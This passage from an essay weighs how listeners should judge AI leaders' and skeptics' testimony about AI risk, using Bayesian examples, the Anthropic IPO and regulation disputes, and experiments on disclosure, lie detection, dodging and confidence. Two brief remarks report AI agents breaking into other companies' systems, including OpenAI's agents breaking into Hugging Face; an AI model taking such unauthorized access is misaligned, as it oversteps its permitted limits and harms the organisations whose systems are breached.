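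Some of Anderson's criteria also apply to advice. A speaker who lies, or who ignores objections to a proposal, is unreliable about what to do as well as about what is true. Credentials are less useful for judging advice, because a doctorate in machine learning doesn't show that its holder understands what a nurse or a farmer would give up for a lower risk. Consensus can even make listeners trust advice less. If they see experts as a separate class with its own interests, they may suspect that the experts agree about what everyone should do because it serves those interests.

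Bennett concedes that values also affect factual testimony. A researcher who worries more about false reassurance than false alarms may reasonably report a higher risk than a colleague with the same evidence. But a listener can approve of the cautious estimate and still reject the policy the researcher recommends.

People can also agree with an expert's policy without trusting the expert's forecast. Someone who sides with LeCun about extinction might support outside testing of new models because it is cheap, or because of some smaller danger, without believing any of Hinton's forecast.

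## What a commercial interest tells a listener

When the head of an AI company warns of catastrophe, many listeners reply that he would say that, because he has a product to sell. Goldman gives this easy reply some support. He thinks that if one expert has a clear reason to mislead and a rival has none, a listener with nothing else to go on should trust the rival more. He adds two qualifications that matter a good deal for AI: an interest can distort the opinions of a sincere expert, and often both experts have one.

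### How much to discount a warning

A commercial interest makes a warning weaker evidence, but it doesn't by itself make the opposite claim more likely. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk from AI is serious, and then hears an executive say that it is. Suppose also that six of every ten such executives would give the warning whether or not the risk were serious, because it helps their companies. Two would give it only if the risk were serious, and two would never give it. The probability of a warning is then 0.8 if the risk is serious and 0.6 if it is not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.33. The warning should therefore raise the listener's estimate from 30% to about 36%.

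In 100 such cases, the risk would be serious in 30, and executives would warn in 24 of those. They would also warn in 42 of the other 70. So 24 of the 66 warnings would be correct, and a warning should raise the listener's belief that the risk is serious from 30% to about 36%.

If more executives would warn regardless, both probabilities go up and the ratio gets closer to 1. If all of them would, the ratio is exactly 1 and the listener's estimate stays at 30%. Noticing the motive therefore doesn't justify concluding that AI is safe.

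Now suppose that warning is costly, so executives warn with probability 0.5 if the risk is serious and 0.1 if it is not. In 100 cases, that makes 15 correct warnings and 7 false ones, so a warning raises the listener's belief that the risk is serious to about 68%. Half of these executives would keep quiet about a serious risk, but a warning from one of them is much stronger evidence because so few would give one if the risk were not serious.

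A warning is evidence against a danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger isn't real. This could happen if lawyers silenced most executives who had found a real danger, while executives who knew of none felt free to boast about imaginary ones. If the probability of a warning were 0.4 when the danger is real and 0.6 when it isn't, a warning would lower a listener's belief in the danger from about 30% to 22%. People who say that no company would talk like this if it meant it are assuming something like these figures. They need an argument for that assumption, since a motive to exaggerate is not enough.

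All these numbers are invented. Experiments can measure how much people discount a disclosed conflict of interest, but how much they should discount this one depends on whether the speaker gains or loses by giving a warning.

### Why a warning might pay

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists the motives that cynics attribute to AI companies for warning about AI risk, though he thinks the risk is real. One is advertising, because an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. Another is distraction, since talk of extinction crowds out complaints about plagiarism and water use. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The Alpena News column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the airlines as a precedent. Their regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board,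 approved no new trunk carrier (major airline) in 40 years.

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, has made this charge against Amodei. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a US law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators working inside the laboratories. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that the requirements impose fixed costs, which a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb but businesses that build many small custom models cannot.

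Sacks had objected in October to a draft bill by Anthropic that treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint that this threshold would eventually cover much smaller firms, presumably because computing keeps getting cheaper.

Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), said that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That phrase helps the critics, because a leading company gives up little if everyone slows down together and may even keep its lead for longer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was already winning the race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing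 to sell shares to the public.

Some people who worry about capture do not use it to dismiss the danger. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to giving him so much power. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This seems the right way to use the charge, because evidence of capture bears mostly on the proposal, and less on whether the danger is real. Bennett similarly distinguishes believing a warning from following advice.

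### Why it might cost

Alexander replies that company heads were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he helped found Anthropic. Alexander's reply is a good answer to the suspicion that somebody invented the warnings for the share sale, but a weaker one to Goldman's point about sincere bias, since a person who has built a company on a belief has a large stake in continuing to believe it.

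Alexander also says that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Comparing people with and without a commercial interest is the right method, and researchers used it to expose the effect of company money on cancer-drug studies. If company interests were producing the warnings, academics should be much less worried. But academics also have something to gain, because their field gets more money and attention when people think it momentous.

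The warnings have lost the companies some political goodwill. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found lawmakers and White House advisers who wanted AI leaders to stop talking about catastrophe and build their products. Republican Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". A company that wants favorable rules would not normally set out to irritate the people who write them. But companies sometimes pursue bad plans, so the irritation is only moderate evidence against capture.

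The details of Amodei's proposals are more informative. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei asks that states be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that companies stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A firm trying to protect itself would presumably ask instead for one mild federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Anthropic's record here is mixed, though. Curi reports that its October draft bill did include federal preemption (the overriding of state laws), and that a senior Anthropic official later backed away from parts of the bill. The company says it opposes preemption unless the federal rules are rigorous.

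*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the laboratories to slow down and to stop asking for anything in return. He was in effect asking them to back their testimony with a commercial sacrifice, and they have done so to a small extent. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators. It also pushed back its release schedule and, according to VandeHei and Allen, delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) notes that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

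That is still far from stopping, and some listeners think that anyone who really feared extinction would stop. But a company that stops alone may lose to its rivals without making the world much safer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. A frightened company and a cynical one could both keep building under those conditions, so continuing to build is poor evidence of cynicism. The delays are better evidence of sincerity, but only to the extent that a few weeks matter to a company in that position.

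Talking about catastrophe may not make it harder for an AI company to hire. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to mention this to the companies they turned down. For Anthropic at least, a reputation for worrying about safety seems to be a commercial asset.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's share offering let outsiders compare what the company said to two audiences. It went public on 19 November 2026 with an offering of about $81 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). In its prospectus, published in October, the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for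 Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of its prospectus, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. A cautious company would probably warn that its product might end humanity whether or not its executives were worried about it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the warning is weak evidence of the executives' views even though it seems to go against the company's interest.

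Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was struck by how briefly the filing mentioned extinction, and he thought Anthropic was playing down both the risk and its own willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company had said little about the risks to everyone except investors. Mills and Mowshowitz can both be right, since she compares the filing with other companies' filings and he compares it with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

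If Anthropic talked about danger mainly to sell itself, it would surely have said more about danger in the document written to sell shares. That counts against the marketing theory, although it hardly shows that Anthropic is candid. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had told the public that this process should go ahead very carefully, "if at all".

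The timing of Amodei's second essay reveals less than critics suggest. It appeared eleven days after the sale, when talk of danger could no longer raise the offer price. But founders who still hold shares also care about the price after a sale.

### A letter that cost little to sign

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

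Employees are useful witnesses because few of them design their company's political strategy, though many may own some of its shares. But most of these signers risked fairly little, since Amodei signed and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so their staff were hardly defying anyone. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count from the first day, when 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's, and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Worried people may prefer to work at Anthropic, or signing may have been more comfortable there. Either explanation would make the signatures less independent of one another than a reader might assume from their number.

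Some signatories went further under their own names. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". His colleague Geoff Penington said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. These remarks are better evidence of private fear than the joint statement, because signing the statement didn't require them.

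Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction, found the joint wording too soft. He thinks the phrase "emerging risks" lets ordinary readers think of hacking incidents when the signatories mean the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defends it, arguing that a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatories. If they are right, the signatories probably do fear what they described, but some of them left out the most important part. Those signatories would have understated their fears, whereas the marketing theory predicts that they would exaggerate the danger.

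### Leaving the company

Hinton is a clearer case of someone who gave something up to speak. He left Google in 2023, which he said freed him to talk about the risks, and afterwards he had no AI company of his own that rules could protect. He was 75 and could have retired anyway, so he gave up less than a younger scientist would have.

Suppose the sacrifice proves that he believes what he says. His warning is then exactly as strong a piece of evidence as his belief. If researchers like him would come to believe in the danger with probability 0.6 when it is serious and 0.3 when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a listener who began at 30% should move to 46%. A bigger sacrifice would not raise that figure. The 68% in the earlier example depended on the executives being honest and also seldom being frightened by a danger that didn't exist.

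A sufficiently suspicious listener can deny that even a resignation shows sincerity. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". People do stage things, and evidence that the resignation was staged would rightly destroy its value as a sign of sincerity. Without such evidence, anyone who treats every sacrifice as part of the plot has decided in advance that no behaviour could show sincerity.

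### Skeptics and safety researchers

Skeptics have interests too, and the same arithmetic applies to them. Nvidia's sales depend on companies continuing to build AI quickly. If a chip seller would dismiss the danger with probability 0.9 when it is not serious and 0.7 when it is, then Huang's dismissal should lower a listener's estimate that the danger is serious from 30% to 25%. His interest doesn't make him wrong or give anyone a reason to go above 30%.

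LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to today's language models, so he gains if people believe those models are limited. Any AI company gains if people believe future machines will be harmless, and it is less obvious that he has a particular interest in that belief. A listener might therefore discount his claim that language models are limited more than his claim that future machines will be harmless.

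Sacks told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". That opinion is convenient for him, since he invests in technology companies and advises a president who wants little regulation. His interests hardly affect his argument about fixed costs, because other people can find out what an audit costs and whether a small firm could pay for it without taking his word.

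Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts the companies' claims about progress, mainly has a reputation at stake. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he presents new reporting as vindicating concerns he had raised first, and refers readers to an argument in his own book. He says that Altman turns to hype when in trouble, and suspects that OpenAI's proposals on superintelligence were meant to distract people from its finances. Someone who has said this for years will naturally be quick to see another example. In Altman's case, outsiders can't be sure how large an interest to allow for, because his statements about his equity in OpenAI are in dispute.

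Safety researchers may have less money at stake than executives, but many depend on grants, and some have written books making claims that would be awkward to retract. Soares, for example, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An institute set up to prevent a catastrophe would also find it hard to announce that the danger didn't exist. Goldman warns that members of a research community may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders to protect their funding. He thinks this bias is harder for a novice to detect than an individual's financial interest, because colleagues who share it will confirm one another's claims.

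Leaders of AI laboratories have an interest in saying that AI is dangerous enough to need careful builders but safe enough for those builders to go ahead, because their companies make most sense if both are true. Amodei says that the risks can be made very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz remarks that Amodei has to say this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. A listener who discounts Amodei's warnings because of this interest should discount his reassurance at least as much.

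A commercial interest therefore distinguishes some individuals from their colleagues, such as Hinton after 2023, but not the three groups from one another. Knowing about it also helps a listener notice the occasional remark that a speaker had good reason not to make. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei named AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was awkward for someone in his job. A comparable remark from a skeptic would be something like Huang telling his customers to buy fewer chips.

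## Experiments on reading honesty and competence from manner

Psychologists can test social judgement more directly in a laboratory than anyone can in the AI dispute, because they know which speakers are lying, dodging a question or wrong. Their experiments cover most of the cues that ubiquitous discrimination depends on.

### Advice from someone who gains by it

A listener who knows that a speaker has an interest at stake still has to decide how much to discount what the speaker says. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore measured how well people do this by having students guess the value of jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes 147 students in two roles. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and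 $30, and gave the estimators written suggestions.

Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of the two groups with this conflict, the estimator could read how the adviser earned money in large bold type under the suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the group averages were as follows.

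| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, no note | Adviser gains from high guesses, with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $4 more when the estimator was going to see a warning about the conflict. The gap between the adviser's suggestion and the estimator's guess grew by only about $2.50, and that increase could be due to chance. Estimators therefore made larger errors with the warning than without it.

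The average guess in the last column is almost exactly right, even though that group did so badly. Most people underestimated the jars, so inflated advice happened to push the average towards the truth, while individual guesses varied widely. Cain recognised the problem and ran a second experiment with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. This time advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000, while conflicted advisers suggested about $236,000 without the disclosure and $255,000 with it.

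Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra bias. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or they may feel that biased advice is acceptable once the listener has been warned. The researchers call the second effect moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. The evidence for moral licensing in general has since weakened. Corrections for publication bias shrink the average effect, and one method reduces it to about zero.

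*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records Sunita Sah's 2019 repeat of the 2011 work as successful. The success concerned the advisers, who again gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict of interest. Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made listeners discount the advice more or guess less accurately. In the combined data from both studies, listeners were still financially worse off with disclosure.

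Another experiment in the dissertation suggests why people discount so badly. Cain and Moore gave 112 students questions such as the size of the US population, along with a suggested answer 50% too high or 50% too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up, and others that it came from someone trying to push them down. The warnings made no significant difference, and answers still followed the suggested number. If estimates of the chance of extinction work the same way, a figure from an executive or a skeptic could affect even a listener who has firmly decided to ignore it.

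These results are mainly about honesty, and they apply only partly to AI. The conflicted advisers knew they were inflating their numbers, whereas Amodei and Huang may believe everything they say. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear the adviser is lying on purpose. Real bias is often unintentional, and listeners who are looking for a liar may not allow for it. Reputation might also restrain public speakers more than it restrained anonymous students. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that disclosure can still make matters worse, but may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

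### Telling lies from truths

In the standard lie-detection experiment, volunteers make true and false statements, and strangers judge which are which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of such experiments, in which 24,483 people judged statements. In a typical experiment, 41 people judged 16 speakers for about 52 seconds each. Overall, people were right about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Fewer than one group in seven averaged above 60%. Police officers, detectives and court judges do no better than students.

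The judges recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Since they also mistook 39% of the truths for lies, a verdict of "lie" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that a speaker was lying, and then judged from the speaker's manner that they were, should raise that estimate to about 34%. This is weak evidence, and people state such verdicts with more confidence than it justifies.

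Lies are hard to detect partly because liars behave only slightly differently from honest people, and partly because people look for the wrong signs. Levine (2018) reports that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous, much as voters held Nixon's sweating against him. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers with a special reason to want to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying. Judges watching silent video believed 47% of these speakers' statements, compared with 54% for speakers with nothing at stake. A frightened whistle-blower could therefore seem less credible than a relaxed executive.

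*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared 66 behavioural cues with people's judgments of who was lying, across 153 samples. The more incompetent a speaker seemed, the more likely people were to judge that the speaker was lying (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match). Listeners apparently find it hard to see someone as both inept and honest. Outsiders may therefore judge a fluent AI expert to be more honest than a clumsy one, even when the two are equally honest.

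Recent experiments had similar results. In *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, published in August 2026, 394 people each judged whether one statement was true or a lie, and 52% were right. Among the non-autistic half, 57.5% were right, but they still missed more than half the lies. *I Told You So!*, a January 2026 replication, tested whether laypeople know which features of a person's words separate lies from truths. They identified two of the ten such features, compared with six of ten in the original study.

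Being more suspicious doesn't clearly help people judge honesty. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* reviews experiments in which suspicious listeners accepted fewer statements but did not reliably judge them better. In some, they caught more lies but also disbelieved more truths. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reports a large replication in which trusting people believed more of what they heard but were no worse at telling lies from truths. An outsider who assumes that everyone in the AI industry lies will disbelieve the honest people as well as the liars, without learning who is lying.

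People are slightly better at telling lies from truth when they ignore most of the speaker's manner. Those who watched silent video scored close to chance, while those who read transcripts did about as well as those who watched and heard the speaker. In the three experiments of *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate*, with 109, 88 and 144 participants, people who judged only how detailed a statement was did better than people who chose their own methods, even when the honest speakers looked away and the liars held the viewer's gaze.

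Public figures are probably harder to judge than laboratory volunteers. In experiments that varied preparation directly, planned statements seemed more truthful and their truth was harder to judge, although comparisons between separate studies were less consistent. The heads of AI companies have answered the same questions many times. Someone with years of real work behind them can also support a misleading claim with detail that a volunteer lying about a film clip lacks.

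The larger limitation is that all these experiments concern statements the speaker knows to be false. They address one part of candour and don't help people choose between speakers who both believe what they say.

### Answers to a different question

A speaker can also lack candour without saying anything false, by answering a different question from the one asked. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, tested whether listeners notice this. In their first experiment, 333 people watched a four-minute mock debate. All of them heard one speaker give the same answer about universal health care, but the question was about health care for some viewers and illegal drugs for others. Afterwards, viewers tried to pick the question the speaker had been asked from a list of four.

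Of the viewers who received no special instructions, 88% picked the question the moderator had asked when the answer matched it, but only 39% did when the speaker dodged. Many believed that the moderator had asked about health care. When 48 other people simply read the answer, 94% could tell which question it fitted, so ambiguity does not explain why the dodge worked.

Rogers and Norton think listeners miss dodges because they are busy deciding whether they like the speaker. When they told viewers to concentrate on whether they liked the speakers, 25% correctly picked the question that had been asked, no better than chance. When they told viewers to watch for whether the speakers answered the question, 69% picked the right one. People who had voted in the 2008 presidential election were no better at noticing dodges than people who hadn't.

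A dodge has to stay close to the subject of the question to work. In a second experiment with 243 people, the same health-care answer followed a question about the War on Terror, and 70% of listeners remembered the question. They rated the speaker's trustworthiness, honesty and other qualities at 2.75 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.28 when the speaker gave that answer to a question about drugs and 3.46 when the speaker answered the question directly. The last two ratings were not significantly different.

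The third experiment, with 275 people, gives the least reason to hope that honesty shows. Listeners penalised hesitation but not evasion. They gave 2.78 to a speaker who answered the actual question with pauses and "um"s, and 3.24 to one who fluently answered a different question.

A simple remedy is to keep the text of the question on the screen. In a fourth experiment with 288 people, this raised correct recall after a dodge from 39% to 88%. Rogers and Norton warn that the vague captions broadcasters sometimes use, such as "the economy", might instead help the dodger, because almost any related answer fits them.

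This research applies to public speakers better than the work on lying does, because a speaker can dodge a question without saying anything false, and perhaps without meaning to. For example, an interviewer might ask the head of an AI lab whether the company would stop training a model that failed its safety tests, and the lab head might answer with how much the company spends on safety tests. A skeptic who is asked whether fine-tuning will control much more capable systems might explain how well it controls today's. Both may be sincere, and may have given a familiar answer without noticing that they missed the question. A listener with a transcript can compare the question with the answer and see the mismatch without any technical knowledge.

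The meaning of the gap is less clear. It is some evidence that the speaker is not being candid, but a lawyer may have forbidden a direct answer, and it is little evidence of whether the speaker is right. Real interviewers can also repeat a question, which the moderator of a recorded mock debate could not do. The method also finds only the omissions that somebody thought to ask about. At Old Dalby, for example, Marshall could have answered every question put to him without mentioning the wheels.

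### Sounding certain

Listeners judge competence, as opposed to honesty, most readily by confidence. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) gave students the forecasts of two fictional financial advisers, who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise (24 stocks, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, 2001). One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that things the adviser called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. The other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified.

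In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had been right about more stocks. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic. It makes some sense, since people who know more are often surer of themselves, but it fails when someone is surer than they should be.

Confidence can also backfire. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) presented people with two witnesses to a car accident, one more confident than the other. According to the British Psychological Society's account, people at first found the confident witness more credible, but the ranking reversed after they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day. In two further experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and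 Tenney found that credibility depended on whether the witness's confidence had been justified. People seem to learn to judge this way. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults marked down informants whose confidence was a bad guide to their accuracy, but children of five and six did not.

Listeners reward confidence in one set of experiments and punish it in another. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the difference depended on how easily people could see the mistakes. They asked students to guess people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%, and the experimenters made each adviser either always right or always wrong.

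In the first experiment, 184 people learned the true weight after each photograph. On a five-point credibility scale, confident advisers scored 4.00 when they were right and 2.23 when they were wrong. Unconfident advisers scored 3.67 when right and 2.84 when wrong. Accuracy affected credibility more than confidence did, and advisers who were wrong were rated more credible if they had sounded unsure.

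The second experiment, with 377 people, hid the adviser's accuracy from some of them. These people rated confident advisers higher than unconfident ones (3.54 against 3.20). They also moved 93% of the way from their own first guess to a confident adviser's figure, but 60% of the way to an unconfident one's. The adviser's actual accuracy made no difference to them.

Another group could find out by giving up one of the lottery tickets they earned for accuracy. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did so, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Confident advisers were about twice as persuasive among people who never checked, but confidence had no effect among people who did. Confidence therefore helped overconfident advisers both by making their advice more persuasive and by making people less inclined to look for errors.

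The same figures suggest that experts lose credibility by admitting uncertainty when listeners cannot see who is right, but lose little once listeners can. In the second experiment, accurate but unconfident advisers lost no significant credibility (4.27 against 4.41). Skipper's argument for humility concerns people who admit ignorance about some other matter, so these experiments do not test it. The experiments also expressed uncertainty only as a percentage. An expert who explains why nobody could know the answer may keep more credibility than an adviser who says only that they are 30% sure of someone's weight.

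Nobody gets feedback on experts' long-run judgement, so all listeners are in the same position as the group without feedback. Going by these experiments, LeCun's flat assurance will persuade more listeners than Hinton's hedged estimate, other things being equal, but the experiments give no reason to think it should. It would be just as mistaken to believe someone who was certain of doom because they sounded certain.

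Outsiders judging near-term accuracy are more like the group that had to pay, because checking old forecasts takes some effort, and people seem least likely to make that effort for the speakers who sound surest. The experiments also included no partisans. Someone who already admires a speaker may explain away an error that would have discredited an unfamiliar adviser.

A speaker's voice carries some information about whether they are right. In *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners* (2025), 277 people in Sweden, the United States and India listened to eyewitness statements and judged whether each was correct. They did better than chance, including those who didn't understand the language. This may not apply to AI forecasts, because listeners were presumably responding in part to the effort of remembering, and someone talking about the next decade of AI isn't recalling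 an event.

### Friends and strangers

Local discrimination is supposed to work better because the judge knows the person. Bond and DePaulo's figures give that idea modest support. In experiments that compared the two directly, judges who had already seen a speaker were right 56% of the time, against 52% for judges who had not. Judges were also more inclined to believe speakers they had already seen. A regular viewer of interviews with Altman has something like this exposure. But Bond and DePaulo left out every study in which judge and speaker already knew each other, so their figures don't measure the effect of real acquaintance.

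*A longitudinal study of the development of emotional deception detection* followed 45 pairs of new friends. Experimenters filmed one friend reacting to pleasant and unpleasant film clips, sometimes genuinely and sometimes faking the reaction. One month into the friendship and again at six months, the other friend tried to guess the real emotions of both the friend and a stranger. People guessed their friends' emotions more accurately than strangers', and among close friends this advantage grew between the two tests. Most of the growth came from a change in how the filmed friend expressed emotion, rather than from the guesser's improved skill. A colleague who reads a laboratory head well may likewise be benefiting from the head's relative openness with that colleague, and the head might not be as open at a press conference.

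Closeness can also make people easier to fool. The same paper discusses a theory that intimacy makes people worse at catching lies because they become more confident in their ability to read a partner and more inclined to believe them. A study of romantic couples supported the theory. In an experiment for *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information*, participants heard what a partner claimed to have rolled on a die. Nearly everyone believed claims of a low number. When the partner claimed a high number, which served the partner's interest, participants were more suspicious of someone described as a stranger than of someone described as a close friend, even though the evidence was the same.

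The 2015 review *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?* describes experiments in which people deceiving friends managed their speech and manner better over time than people deceiving strangers. It concludes that familiarity probably helps the deceiver more than the listener.

Acquaintance would be more useful if some people were reliably bad at lying, because their colleagues could learn to recognise their lies. Sarah Volz and colleagues looked for such people in recordings of 80 students and staff at Miami University. Each person had described someone they liked and someone they disliked, once truthfully and once falsely. According to the British Psychological Society, Volz's team found very limited support for the idea that some people are better liars than others, and argued that some lies are easier to detect.

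These experiments all test whether people can read a friend's face and voice, but people usually discover lies by other means, which is a better argument for local knowledge. The psychologist Nuria Sanchez describes a combined analysis of four studies in which people recalled how they had found out a lie. Of the signs they reported, 17% were in the liar's behaviour and 82% were other evidence, such as information from other people or facts that contradicted the story. People detect lies more accurately in experiments that give them such information.

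The residents around Sellafield had plenty of evidence like this. Laboratory studies of friendship leave it out, so their weak results give us reason to doubt a colleague's impression of someone's sincerity, but much less reason to doubt what the colleague saw. An employee who has read the internal results of a safety test can compare them with what the company announced, even if the employee is bad at reading faces.

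## Surveys of whom the public trusts on AI

Polls show what people conclude about the real heads of AI companies, usually from news reports and without having met them. Unlike experimenters, pollsters cannot score the answers as right or wrong. Most Americans have little or no trust in these leaders. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 3% of adults had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, 29% had "not so much", and 45% had none at all.

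In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. So the public largely shares a fear that Amodei and Altman have voiced, but distrusts people in their position.

### Distrusting the leaders and sharing the worry

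At least 47% of adults must hold both opinions, because the 74% with little or no trust and the 73% who are concerned add up to 147%.

This is consistent, because distrusting a warning doesn't give people evidence that AI is safe, and they may have other reasons to worry. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver brings up *The Terminator*, a film about killer robots, and says that people relate to it. Someone whose fear came from a film, or from news of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, didn't need to trust Amodei to become worried.

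People may also worry because they distrust the leaders. Anyone who thinks a company is careless or greedy has more reason to fear what it is building. Amodei seems to recognise this distrust, since Common Dreams (2026) reports him saying that Americans always suspect big technology companies of finding some new way "to screw them over". This suspicion is about how the companies will behave and doesn't imply that their warnings are false. The Quinnipiac answers fit this explanation fairly well, since 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

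The totals cannot show which explanation matters more. If distrust adds to the worry, people with no trust in the leaders should be more worried than people with some trust. Breaking down the answers about worry by level of trust would show whether they are.

The public also agrees with several of the leaders that AI development should slow down. Fortune reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, when the heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted American companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. People who don't want the companies to check themselves would be expected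 to answer this way, so the public's agreement with the leaders shouldn't be read as deference.

### Judging people one has barely heard of

The results are just as bad when pollsters name individual executives. In August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 people (Euronews, 2026) aged 18 to 34 about nine executives. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, with 35% trusting him, while 81% did not trust Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir.

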